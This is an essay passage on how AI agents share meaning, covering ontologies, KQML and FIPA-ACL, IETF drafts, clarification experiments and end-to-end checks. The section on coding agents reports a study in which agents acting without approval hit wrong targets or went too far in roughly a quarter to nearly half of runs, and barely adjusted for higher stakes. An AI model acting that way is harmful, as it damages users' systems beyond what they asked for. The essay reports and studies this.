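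The same method works for the repair agents. Their ontology could state that a fault *f* has high priority only if work on it must start within four hours of the report:

high(f) ⇒ start(f) − report(f) ≤ 4 hours

The repair agent can keep its extra levels, "urgent" and "critical", but if it now puts a high-priority job off until later in the week, it breaks a rule that software can test.

Gruber compared such definitions to the type declarations in a software library. Software can check that a statement is logically consistent with an ontology, just as a compiler checks data against type declarations. He also proposed that an agent has committed to an ontology if its observable actions are consistent with the definitions. The repair agent may store priorities as numbers from one to five, provided it starts high-priority jobs on time. In a footnote, Gruber added that the real commitment comes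 from the programmers, who have to use the terms consistently.

He claimed that a shared ontology guarantees only that an agent's answers will not contradict the definitions, not that the agent can answer a given question. He left open how groups of people reach agreement on definitions, and called the usefulness of shared ontologies a hypothesis that other researchers were still testing.

### KQML and FIPA-ACL

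Gruber thought that programs exchanging knowledge needed to agree on three things: a language for writing statements, a protocol for exchanging them, and a specification of what the statements are about. The agent languages of the 1990s provided for all three. American researchers developed KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, early in the decade. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later developed its Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL. Both languages drew on speech-act theory, which treats requests, promises and assertions as actions people perform by speaking.

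An invented request from the service agent, in the style of FIPA-ACL and with shortened agent names, looks like this:

```
(request
  :sender    service-agent
  :receiver  repair-agent
  :content   "((action repair-agent (repair boiler-12 high)))"
  :language  fipa-sl
  :ontology  building-repairs)
```

The opening word is the performative, which states what kind of act the message performs. Here it is a request, but it could also be `inform` or `propose`. The `:language` line names the content language, in this case FIPA's logical notation SL, so the receiver can parse the content. The `:ontology` line names the vocabulary that defines `repair` and `high`. KQML messages had much the same layout, with performatives such as `tell` and `ask-one`. They could carry content in KIF (Knowledge Interchange Format), which Gruber also used for his axioms.

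Because these lines are separate, a repair agent that doesn't recognise `building-repairs` can refuse the request instead of guessing. FIPA-ACL included a `not-understood` performative for such replies.

The ontology parameter in a FIPA-ACL message gives the receiver only the ontology's name. Fleming and colleagues call the parameter "merely a label", because FIPA-ACL had no way to reconcile the ontologies of two agents whose makers had not given them the same one in advance. Two firms could both name their ontology `building-repairs` but define `high` differently, and every message between their agents would still parse.

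### Beliefs that no outsider can check

FIPA also defined the performatives themselves in terms of the sender's state of mind, and those definitions drew the best-known objection to the language. An agent that uses `inform` must believe the statement it sends, intend the receiver to believe it too, and not think the receiver already has a view on it.

In the late 1990s the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh pointed out that nobody outside an agent can check whether it meets these conditions. Suppose the repair agent informs the service agent that a technician is on the way, and no technician is. The repair agent broke the standard if it believed no technician was coming, but not if it was merely mistaken. The service agent's owner can tell that the message was false, but not what the repair agent believed. Access to the repair agent's code might not help, because most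 programs have no component that anyone could identify as a belief. Competing companies have little use for a standard if nobody can establish that one of them has broken it.

Singh instead proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. An agent that sends `inform` commits itself to the truth of the statement, and an agent that agrees to a request commits itself to carrying it out. Anyone with a record of the messages can list the agents' commitments to one another and compare them with what happened. If no technician came, the repair agent broke its commitment, whatever it believed. Gruber's test has the same advantage because it depends only on observable actions.

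Defenders of the mental definitions could reply that these definitions explain why an agent sends a message, which helps a designer program an agent to plan its own conversations. But the explanation doesn't help a stranger decide whether to trust the agent. The choice of definition matters again because agents that work together through A2A are just as opaque to each other.

Commitments still depend on shared terms. If the repair agent promised to "start" within four hours, whether it kept the promise depends on what counts as starting.

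### Why developers left these languages behind

Yuan and colleagues attribute the limited use of KQML and FIPA-ACL mainly to their hand-built ontologies, which made the languages hard to extend to new subjects and to connect to web services. Later efforts to describe web services formally, such as OWL-S, were also brittle and laborious to build. Fleming and colleagues add that the formal content languages were themselves a burden.

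These are brief retrospective judgements, but they fit the question that Gruber left open. If one company builds all the agents, its programmers can settle the meaning of "high" in a meeting and have little need for a formal ontology. The ontology would be valuable for agents built by a hundred companies, but no one has the authority to make every company adopt it.

Today's protocols avoid this effort by leaving meaning out. Most of the 18 that Yuan and colleagues surveyed offer little support for clarifying a request, aligning the two sides' context or verifying that an action matched the intended meaning. Developers instead handle these tasks through prompts, wrappers (code that connects an agent or tool to something else) and application-specific logic.

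In the repair example, a developer might add "treat high as same-day" to the service agent's prompt. This works until the repair firm renames its levels or another developer connects a different agent and writes a different rule. Neither rule appears in the messages, so an engineer investigating a late repair would have to find and read both prompts. Yuan and colleagues count such hidden arrangements as technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save work now and create more later.

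Their survey measures protocols against human conversation, in which people ask, confirm and correct one another. By that standard, a protocol falls short even if its designers deliberately left meaning to the applications. The designers of MCP and A2A could defend that choice by pointing to KQML and FIPA-ACL, whose richer semantics made them less flexible.

LLMs ease one of the old difficulties with shared ontologies. Gruber's software, Ontolingua, translated the axioms into forms that different systems could use, but it passed the explanatory text along without interpreting it. An LLM agent can read that text, so a few clear sentences defining "high" may now guide an agent that has no logic engine. However, software cannot check a sentence for consistency the way it can check an axiom, so the agent's owner has to trust the model's interpretation.

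### A proposed ontology layer for agents

Some engineers want to reintroduce ontologies on top of the new protocols. *Ontology-based Semantic Interaction for Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small common vocabulary for describing what agents can do and what they request from each other. Protocols such as A2A could carry it in their existing messages.

The proposal is far from a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The fourth version is dated 19 October 2026 and expires on 22 April 2027. All four authors work for AsiaInfo Technologies, a company in Beijing. They intend the draft for the standards track, but no IETF working group has adopted it. Nor has one adopted the wider effort it belongs to, Dynamic Multi-agent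 Secured Collaboration. *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC)* (Wang, 2026) proposed a session for that effort, but the session was still listed as a request in June.

A separate IETF effort on agent protocols has drawn more support. In a non-binding show of hands at a July meeting, participants favoured forming a working group by 154 to 51, according to draft minutes (IETF, 2026). The discussion centred on sessions and on carrying context between parties, and one participant asked the group not to redo others' work on semantics. Outside the IETF, the W3C Semantic Agent Communication Community Group has drafted a charter for a formal ontology of agent communication.

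#### Identifiers in place of words

Zhang and colleagues propose adding a "semantic envelope" to a task message. The envelope names an ontology and its version, at least one capability the task needs, and the intent behind the task. It can also bind a word to a particular sense. In their example, the envelope for a request to translate a technical document binds "LLM" to the concept of a large language model in a computer-science ontology, so that the translator doesn't take it for the Master of Laws degree.

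Free text may accompany these identifiers but may not replace them wherever the meaning affects a decision. The receiver must not repair an ambiguous value by guessing. After checking, it must reach one of three results:

| Result | Condition | What the receiver may do |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | It has validated every required reference and constraint | Rely on the shared meaning, though it still needs separate authorization to act |
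| Incompatible | It finished checking and found a conflict | Not proceed as if the meanings matched |
| Indeterminate | It could not finish checking, for example because a definition was unavailable | Not proceed as if the meanings matched |

If two agents use different ontologies, they need a mapping between their terms. The mapping must specify its direction, the versions it covers and the conditions under which it holds. An agent must not assume that a mapping also works in reverse, or that two mappings can be chained, unless their authors have said so.

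These cautious rules create a lot of work. Twenty ontologies would need up to 20 × 19 = 380 one-way mappings, and a new version of any one of them could require fresh ones. If every ontology mapped to and from one common vocabulary, 40 mappings would be enough, provided the authors had approved chaining through it. Madnick's database mediator saved work in a similar way, but it could rely on arithmetic, and most terms can't be converted that way.

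#### What changed between April and October

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) narrowed their claims considerably during that year. In an April version under the same title, they promised "deterministic semantic interoperability across domains". If several mappings were possible and local policy did not decide between them, agents were to choose the one with the highest confidence score. In one example, a request for "radiology-report-summary" matched an agent offering "clinical-note-summarize" with a score of 0.91, which was high enough for the requesting agent to discover the other.

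A radiology report and a clinical note are different documents, and a similarity score for their labels does not establish that a tool for one will handle the other. In the October version, a score of 0.91 only identifies a candidate. Even at 0.99, the result is indeterminate until the receiver has validated and accepted a mapping. The October version also drops the rule that the same ontology and compatible versions amount to a direct match, and it now disclaims any automatic interpretation of free text.

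The October rules would handle a declared unit conflict well, because the receiver must stop and may not convert silently. They might not have saved the Mars Climate Orbiter, however. Zhang and colleagues require values to use the units defined in the shared profile, and the orbiter's interface specification already contained such a rule. The basic envelope has no field for each value's unit, so unless the profile added one, a message mistakenly written in pound-force seconds could still pass every check.

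The draft also does not supply the ontologies, leaving others to write the definitions for each industry. Its examples show expected behaviour, not test results from working software.

### A test of a shared context

Fleming and colleagues report a test and propose two new layers above HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic. The lower layer standardises the form of messages and covers much of what A2A and MCP already do. The upper one, the semantic layer, sets up a "shared context", a machine-readable definition of a domain's concepts, tasks and parameters.

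Two agents begin with a handshake in which one lists the contexts it supports, such as version 2.1 of a travel context and version 1.0 of a supply-chain context. The other picks one that it also supports, and the first confirms the choice. From then on, the content of every message must validate against that context, and the agents can reuse the agreement in later exchanges.

The semantic layer then binds the sender's words to the fields of the context. For a flight, these fields include a date and codes for the origin and destination. If a value could mean several things, as "New York" could, the layer sends a formal query that names the unclear field. It must do this for every field it cannot settle, unlike an agent that decides for itself whether to ask.

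The handshake compares names, so Fleming and colleagues' criticism of FIPA-ACL still partly applies to it. If two agents hold different definitions under the same name and version, both will confirm the match. A central registry with fixed versions would reduce that risk. Agents with no context in common have nothing to select.

#### Set-up and results

Fleming and colleagues compared three ways of handling a request. In the first, the model guessed in a single call and could not ask questions. In the second, it could choose to ask a question in ordinary language. In the third, their own protocol, the model marked each field as settled, ambiguous or missing and sent a query for each ambiguous or missing field.

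The experiments used two sets of material. One was a collection of general-knowledge questions, many with several valid readings. The other came from recorded flight-booking dialogues, where a request counted as ambiguous if it left open which of eight airlines the customer wanted. All the experiments ran on both Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Gemma, a weaker model from Google. The table gives the share of correct answers.

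| Material | Model | Guessing | Free clarification | Shared context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions (1,172) | Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| | Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Unambiguous questions (830) | Sonnet | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| | Gemma | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ambiguous flight requests (57) | Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| | Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |
| Unambiguous flight requests (273) | Sonnet | 23% | 33% | 66% |
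| | Gemma | 29% | 52% | 86% |

The shared context beat guessing on every set of ambiguous items. It also beat free clarification on those items, though by less. Sonnet rarely asked for clarification when it was free to, averaging only 1.10 calls per item on ambiguous questions. The protocol averaged 2.00 because it always sent a query.

The flight results need more careful interpretation. There were only 57 ambiguous requests, so Sonnet's lead over free clarification, 72% against 67%, comes to about three requests. A rerun of free clarification for a later comparison scored 68%, one request more than the first run. Guessing also did badly on unambiguous flight requests, where it was right 23% of the time and the protocol 66%. Something besides the missing airline was causing wrong guesses, and it probably accounts for part of the protocol's gain on ambiguous requests too.

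#### Removing the definitions

An extra exchange might help even without a shared definition. To separate the effect of the exchange from that of the definition, Fleming and colleagues ran a version of the protocol that kept the procedure but hid the candidate values, such as the list of eight airlines. They tested it with Sonnet on all the flight requests and a sample of 300 questions.

On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. On ambiguous flight requests, it stayed at 72%. Fleming and colleagues explain that anyone can notice that a customer hasn't named an airline, even without knowing which airlines are available. Noticing that a general-knowledge question has two readings requires knowledge of the subject, which the candidate values supplied.

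They also credit the definitions with saving model calls on flights. Their figures don't support this, because the version without candidate values also used one call per flight request. The saving came from working through the fields in a fixed procedure. On unambiguous questions, the definitions did cut the model's calls from two per question to one.

With the candidate values, both models made exactly two calls on average for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones, a perfect separation. The list of readings most likely gave the answer away, since an ambiguous question comes with several readings and a clear one does not. People had already annotated these questions, but Fleming and colleagues describe the possible readings of open questions as unbounded. A working system would need someone to compile the list before the question arrived, so the definitions that helped most would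 also be the hardest to write.

The test also used a program that answered each of the model's questions with the correct interpretation from the annotations. A real customer might reply "whichever is easiest" or not reply at all. Each configuration ran once, with no tests of statistical significance, and the scoring accepted an answer if it contained the expected text or the expected text contained it. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. They all work for Cisco, which sells networking equipment, and their lower layer incorporates a messaging protocol that one of them, Luca Muscariello, helped to write.

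The experiment also tested something simpler than an ontology in Gruber's sense. A shared context can be an ordinary schema, and the part the researchers removed was a list of permitted values. The experiment is evidence that such lists help a model spot an unclear question, but it did not test whether axioms about how concepts relate would help further.

### When agents share a definition and still disagree

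Even a full ontology leaves room for disagreement. Suppose a service agent and a repair agent both adopt the rule that work on a high-priority fault must start within four hours of the report. A customer phones at 9:00, and the service agent opens a record at 11:30. The service agent treats the call as the report and expects a technician by 13:00. The repair agent treats the record as the report and sends one at 14:00, before its own deadline of 15:30.

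The ontology could define "report" as the moment when the customer first tells the firm about the fault, but then somebody has to decide whether an unopened e-mail counts as telling the firm. Each new definition uses words that an agent may apply differently, so adding definitions moves the disagreement to other words.

Gruber's formal axiom for connected parts has the same gap. It gives conditions that must hold if two parts are connected, but does not specify which parts are connected. One program might record two glued panels as connected while another counts only bolted ones, and neither would contradict the axiom. Ontolingua accepted "if and only if" definitions, which would settle the case by stating exactly when parts are connected, but the terms in such a definition would need to be defined the same way. Systems might also enforce different rules, because when Ontolingua could not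 express a rule in a system's language, it informed the user and continued without it.

There was a gap between the best and worst models in the misreading test by Yang and colleagues, which is some evidence that agents diverge in this way. People do too, as with the term "specific gravity" on Air Canada's fuelling form.

Supporters of ontologies can answer that the chain of definitions can end at something both sides can measure, such as the time the phone system logged the call, or a newton-second, which is defined by physical standards. Each further definition also tends to leave fewer and rarer disagreements. Two firms that disagree only about unopened e-mails are much better off than two that disagree about what "high" means.

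A shared ontology works less well for terms that depend on judgement. In the simulated office, for example, the approval for a ticket seemed to cover a copy of it. An ontology could define an approval as a signed record attached to a ticket, but two agents could accept that definition and still disagree about whether the copy is the same ticket. At that point, it may be quicker for one of them to ask.

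## The case for plain language with clarifying questions

Asking a question takes one message, whereas a new definition has to reach everyone who uses the ontology. Supporters of plain language also argue that no vocabulary written in advance can anticipate every task, and that people manage without one by asking, confirming and correcting each other as they go. Agents built on language models can do the same, so developers could let them write ordinary sentences and have the receiver check its interpretation with the sender before acting.

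### How people establish that they have understood

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan gave a well-known account of this process in *Grounding in Communication* (1991). People in conversation rely on what Clark and Brennan call common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that each person thinks the other shares. They add to it in two phases, a presentation phase in which the speaker says something and an acceptance phase in which the listener gives evidence of having understood it.

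People look for positive evidence that they have been understood and don't just assume that silence means understanding. The evidence may be a nod or an "uh-huh", continued attention, or a next remark that makes sense as a reply. The next remark can also expose a mistake. If a traveller asks when her flight leaves and the clerk answers "Gate 12", she knows at once that he misheard.

People need to establish understanding only well enough for "current purposes", so how much evidence they want depends on what is at stake. A nod is enough for gossip, but someone taking down a telephone number usually repeats the digits. Speakers and listeners also try to keep their combined effort low. A speaker may say "the blue one" and let the listener ask which one if there are two, which is often less work than giving a perfect description. On this account, "get me to New York next Tuesday" is a sensible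 opening request if the two parties will keep talking, but it becomes dangerous if the receiver acts on it without further conversation.

Task states in A2A, such as "working", show the planning agent that the booking agent has taken on the job, but not which Tuesday it will try to book.

### An exchange that repairs the booking

Suppose the planning agent sends the New York request on Thursday 8 October 2026. Before buying anything, the booking agent restates the task as one economy seat to Kennedy airport on Tuesday 13 October and asks for confirmation. The planning agent checks this against its conversation with the traveller and replies that she needs to fly to Newark on 20 October. The booking agent restates the corrected task, the planning agent confirms it, and the booking agent pays.

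The booking agent may have had no doubt about the date, so if it had asked only about what seemed unclear, it might have asked which airport and then booked Newark for the wrong Tuesday. A restatement lets the sender correct a reading that the receiver never thought to question.

This works only if the receiver restates the message in more definite terms. If the booking agent had repeated "next Tuesday", the planning agent would have agreed. Likewise, reading "10" back to the orbiter's engineers would not have revealed the mismatch, whereas "10 newton-seconds" could have prompted someone to check the code.

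The sender also has to know the answer. If the traveller never mentioned an airport, the planning agent must ask her. If it guesses instead, the booking agent will take the guess as confirmation and have less reason to doubt it than before it asked.

### Agents that talk once and then use a translator

Confirming every message would be slow for systems that exchange thousands of them. *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems* (Janz, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that two agents resolve the differences between their ontologies in conversation, then generate ordinary software to translate between them. The document is an Internet-Draft by individual authors from Huawei, Ciena and Telefónica about the systems that run telecommunications networks.

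Each agent first makes explicit the ontology implied by its own system's data model. The two agents then compare ontologies by exchanging descriptions, examples and counter-examples, consulting standards, and, if necessary, questioning a human expert. They use the agreed correspondences to generate a translator that runs without a language model. They resume the conversation if either data model changes or the translator can't handle a case.

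Some differences are only in names, and a dictionary entry resolves them. Others are in structure, as when one system describes a network as a single topology with many layers and another describes a separate network for each layer. The hardest case is a concept that one side lacks altogether. Janz and colleagues prefer that side to add the concept to its own ontology and record the change. The agents should follow a clear operating rule where one covers the case, and call in a person when neither a description nor a rule is enough. If no description can bridge the gap, the agents must report that rather than invent a match.

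In one of the draft's sketches, a new measuring instrument sends a management system a plain-language message stating what it observes, in what units and how accurately. The system's agent asks clarifying questions only if this kind of evidence is new to it. This saves work, but the agent could mistake a new kind of evidence for a familiar one. Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators asked little about the spacecraft because they assumed it was like Mars Global Surveyor.

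Janz and colleagues test a translator mainly by sending data through it and back to see whether the original returns. This test can pass even when the meaning is wrong. If the agents mistakenly agree that one system's pound-force seconds are the other's newton-seconds, the translator will turn 10 into 10 and back into 10. Janz and colleagues warn in their draft that a confident but wrong correspondence does more damage than an admitted doubt. They report no trials and present their use cases only as illustrations.

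### Does a required format make models reason worse?

Plain language may also help the model that writes the message. The steps a model has already written help it with the next one, and a schema that requires the answer immediately may leave no room for those steps.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) drew attention to this argument. It found that format restrictions could hinder reasoning, especially when constrained decoding forced the model to write JSON. The same restrictions improved accuracy on classification, where the model only has to choose a label.

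Later experiments looked for the cause. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free answers with answers in four formats, using ten models released in 2024 and 2025. All six openly available models lost accuracy on average. On the reasoning tests, the instruction to use a format lowered their accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6. Most of the loss therefore came from asking the model to reason and format at the same time, and a better decoder would recover little of it.

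Three of the four commercial models did as well or slightly better when the prompt asked for a format. But constrained decoding badly hurt one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, in formats other than JSON.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the loss depends on how close a model is to its limits. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% whether it reasoned in prose or filled in a JSON structure. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89% in prose but 53% in JSON. Lee and colleagues found no loss in some commercial models, including Haiku, and Fan's set-up probably explains much of the difference. The JSON structure required the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and many of Haiku's answers were cut off at the length limit. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the space, so length was not the only cause.

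Stronger models may still lose some accuracy with structured formats on the hardest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems. However, Fan cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026, a different work from the protocol survey) that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The two sides mostly agree that the remedy is to let the model reason in prose and fill in the format afterwards. In Fan's test this raised Haiku from 54% to 82%, compared with 89% with no format. The planning agent can therefore reason about "next Tuesday" in sentences and still send a typed date. The experiments support reasoning in plain language, but they give little reason to send the result as prose.

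Tool calls need more care, because a developer can force a model to call a tool immediately. When Fan did this with GPT-4o-mini, the model usually submitted an answer with no visible reasoning, and its score fell from 60% to 10%. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, but small models are attractive for routine handoffs because they are cheap. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the failure to worry about in such models as "wrong answer, valid schema".

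### The argument that prose is also too narrow

*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) objects to plain language from the opposite direction, arguing that agents should not use human language among themselves at all.

Inside a language model, whatever it has read and worked out takes the form of long lists of numbers. To send a message, the model has to turn its internal state *h* into words *l*, and the receiver has to form its own state *ĥ* from those words:

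*h* → *l* → *ĥ*

Many different states can produce the same sentence, so the receiver cannot recover the sender's exact state from the text. Zhou and colleagues measure the loss in each exchange as the squared distance between the sender's state and the receiver's, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and add it up over the conversation. They argue that this total cannot reach zero while agents rely on text, even with better prompts or longer memories. They want new models, trained from the start to work in groups, that exchange structured numerical messages and keep a stable sense of their own role.

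The loss is real but matters only if it changes the task. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, a handoff succeeds when the receiver's task is among the descriptions equivalent to the intended one. The message "Newark, 20 October" omits nearly everything in the planning agent's internal state but still gets the traveller to her meeting. The running total is also misleading because a sum of squared distances can never decrease, so even a correction that brought the receiver closer to the intended meaning would add to it.

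Zhou and colleagues offer a theoretical argument and no experiment of their own. They accept that plain language helps people supervise and debug agents, and leave open how to keep that benefit. Models from different companies also represent information differently, so numerical messages between them would need an agreed meaning. An engineer investigating a wrong booking could not tell which Tuesday a list of numbers stood for.

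### Do agents ask when they should?

Fleming and colleagues let Claude Sonnet ask questions, but it rarely did, and larger tests in 2026 showed that other systems rarely asked either.

Wen, Dong and colleagues studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026). They began with 203 cases in which a researcher had reworded a question after seeing an agent's first answer. In 176 of them, the final version added information, most often the question's scope, such as its period or place. They then removed the same kinds of information from existing test questions and gave both versions to three agents.

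Most often, the agents gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four comparisons, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing, perhaps because agents notice larger gaps more easily. The reports met the researchers' needs less well, but for the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the sources supported the claims about as often as before. Checking the citations would therefore do little to reveal that a report had answered a different question.

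These agents had no instruction to look for gaps. A wrong report wastes the reader's time, but agents that change live systems can do more harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of this kind on 69 routine jobs for software teams, such as deleting an old branch of a project's code. Each request had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action and the target and in how much damage a mistake could do. The agents acted without a person approving each action.

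| Agent program and model | Asked a question | Did only the right thing | Hit a wrong target or went too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent stopped without either acting or asking.

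The same model asked clarifying questions three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool. The extra questions replaced some correct actions and some silent stops, but they did not prevent mistakes. The model went wrong in about 32% of runs in both programs.

Vague targets caused the most trouble. When agents acted, they did only the right thing in 68% of runs where the request named the target exactly, but in only 9% at the vaguest level. Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer. But raising the possible damage hardly changed their behaviour. They acted in 65.5% of low-risk runs and 64.0% of high-risk runs.

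People would treat those two cases differently, because their standard of evidence rises with the stakes. A simple rule captures the idea. If *p* is the chance that the receiver has misread the request, *L* the loss from acting on the misreading and *c* the cost of a question, the receiver should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

With a 5% chance of error and a nonrefundable $400 ticket, the expected loss is $20, which justifies a question that takes the traveller a minute. If the ticket is refundable for a $5 fee, the expected loss is 25 cents and the agent may as well go ahead without asking. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested responded to something like the probability of error, *p*, and almost ignored the size of the loss, *L*.

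#### Asking too much, and asking badly

Telling a model to ask more often is not enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. According to a judging model in *LHAW* (2026), a test on long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs where it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' results on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions, because the extra answers included irrelevant or unusable information.

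Training seems to help more. Li and colleagues reward a model for a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

gain = log *p*(correct answer with the reply) − log *p*(correct answer without it)

Suppose the chance of booking the right flight is one in six. Asking "Could you tell me more?" may draw the reply "It's for a meeting", which doesn't change the chance, so the reward is zero. The answer to "Which airport?" triples the chance to one in two, for a reward of log 3. A separate reward teaches the model when to ask, using examples labelled as ambiguous or clear.

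An agent trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked a clarifying question for 85.6% of the vague instructions in its test. Across vague and clear instructions together, it judged correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. Its developers ran the test themselves.

### When more conversation does not help

The failed debates that Pitre and colleagues collected show how agents can hold on to a mistake even after exchanging many messages. The models were openly available, most of them much weaker than the leading commercial ones, and they were debating rather than handing off work.

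Persistent wrong framing of the question separated failed debates from successful ones more than any other error. It appeared in 60% of the 2,277 failed debates outside programming, compared with 8% of successful ones. Across all 3,211 failed debates, the rate was 62%. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the labelling model was told that the failed debates had failed but was not told the outcome of the successful ones. Still, a difference this large is hard to explain by labelling alone.

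Discussion did repair some errors. In about 61% of debates the first majority was wrong, and about a third of those groups recovered. Agents who started with the right answer against a wrong majority changed the group's answer in 6% of debates and failed to change it in 14%. New errors were most common in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers.

This weakens the case for clarification less than it first appears, because nobody in a debate knows the correct answer, whereas the planning agent has the traveller's own words and can recognise a wrong restatement. The debates resemble a handoff in which the planning agent has itself misunderstood the traveller. It would then approve the booking agent's restatement of the wrong date, and both agents would proceed with more confidence.

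Some of the debates had a supervisor who could ask clarifying questions and make the final decision. These groups switched back and forth between answers less often, but they failed about as often as groups without a supervisor. Letting the agents retrieve outside evidence helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required facts from several documents.

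## The case for checking the result instead of the message

Retrieval helped the debating agents because it brought in evidence that none of them had written. Supporters of end-to-end checks apply the same idea. They expect people and agents to misread some messages in any format, so they want the system to compare the outcome with the original requirement or an independent measurement before the outcome does harm.

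NASA took this view of the orbiter's loss from the start. In JPL's first announcement, Weiler blamed the failure to detect the error. NASA's investigation board wrote that spacecraft projects make mistakes but usually have enough safeguards to catch them before they threaten the mission. Tom Gavin, a senior JPL administrator, told reporters that a single error should not have caused the loss of the spacecraft (*Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*).

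A check on the output would have exposed the breach of the specification, and it could also expose mistakes that no specification mentions.

### When every part works and the system fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gives a more general reason to check the whole system. For *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, she studied five accidents of the late 1990s, including the loss of the orbiter. Most were what she calls system accidents, in which the components met their specifications but their combined behaviour caused the accident.

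The Mars Polar Lander is a purer example than the orbiter, whose ground software broke a specification. A sensor in each of the lander's legs produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground, but it also gave a brief false signal when the leg unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew about this signal, but the software requirements did not describe it, so the programmers made no allowance for it. Most likely, the software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The lander would then have hit the ground at 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.5. This was also a semantic interface mismatch, because the software gave a well-formed signal the wrong meaning.

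A backup may not help with such faults. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main guidance computer shut down when it met an unexpected value. The backup was processing the same value and shut down too, as its designers had intended.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson argues that making each component reliable is no longer enough to prevent accidents. Her alternative method, STAMP, starts from constraints on the whole system. *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on her work, gives the example of the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where one constraint would be never to let the chemical MIC touch water. Engineers can test that constraint without knowing which valve or worker might let the water in.

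Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, make the same point with lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting every way a ship might sink. But they rank protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues prefer to remove the hazard, for example with connectors that make it harder to join the wrong wires.

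By that ranking, a unit type that stops a program from writing pound-force seconds is better than a check that catches them later. Checks are easier to justify where designers can't remove the hazard, as with a traveller's sentence.

### What an end-to-end check needs

A check needs an independent reference, a condition that code can evaluate as true or false for a given result, and a rule for what to do when the check fails.

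The orbiter had a usable reference in the velocity changes that it calculated on board and transmitted in metric units. Suppose that software on the ground had compared them with the figures from the AMD file and accepted a difference of up to 10%:

|Δv(file) − Δv(onboard)| ÷ Δv(onboard) ≤ 0.10

For the earlier hypothetical firing, the file implies 1.6 mm/s and the onboard figure would be 7.1 mm/s. The difference of 5.5 mm/s is about 77% of the onboard figure, so the check fails. It would have failed by the same percentage for every other firing.

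The onboard figures were independent of the unit error, but both programs used the manufacturer's model of how the thrusters performed. A mistake in that model would have affected both figures, and the check would have passed. Radio tracking did not depend on the model, but it showed only a small part of each push.

The New York ticket has to be checked against the traveller's own words or her calendar, or confirmed with her. If the booking agent compares the ticket with its own reading of the planning agent's message, the two will match even when that reading is wrong. Once someone has settled the facts, the check is simply whether the airport is Newark and the date is 20 October 2026.

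Checking a result against a good reference helps only if someone is responsible for acting on a mismatch. In April 1999, a wrong constant in a Titan rocket's software made it report a roll rate of zero. The rocket was turning with the Earth on the launch pad, so that reading should have raised an alarm. According to Leveson, nobody was assigned to monitor the figure, and the rocket left its satellite in an unusable orbit.

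The orbiter's team had no agreed rule for its emergency course correction either. NASA's board recommended that the Polar Lander team set specific criteria for its own fifth correction, appoint one person to lead it, and rehearse it if possible. There must also be enough time to act on a rule. Dulac and colleagues point out that air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. A booking agent could similarly hold a seat and pay only after the check passes.

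### A test with lists of requirements

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested a check of this kind on agents that handled artificial business requests. One request asked the agents to decide whether to grant administrator access, require a security review and allow a vendor's VPN, a private network connection. It contained two firm requirements, which can be written as predicates with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

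admin_grant = 1 ⇒ security_review = 1

security_review = 1 ⇒ vendor_vpn = 0

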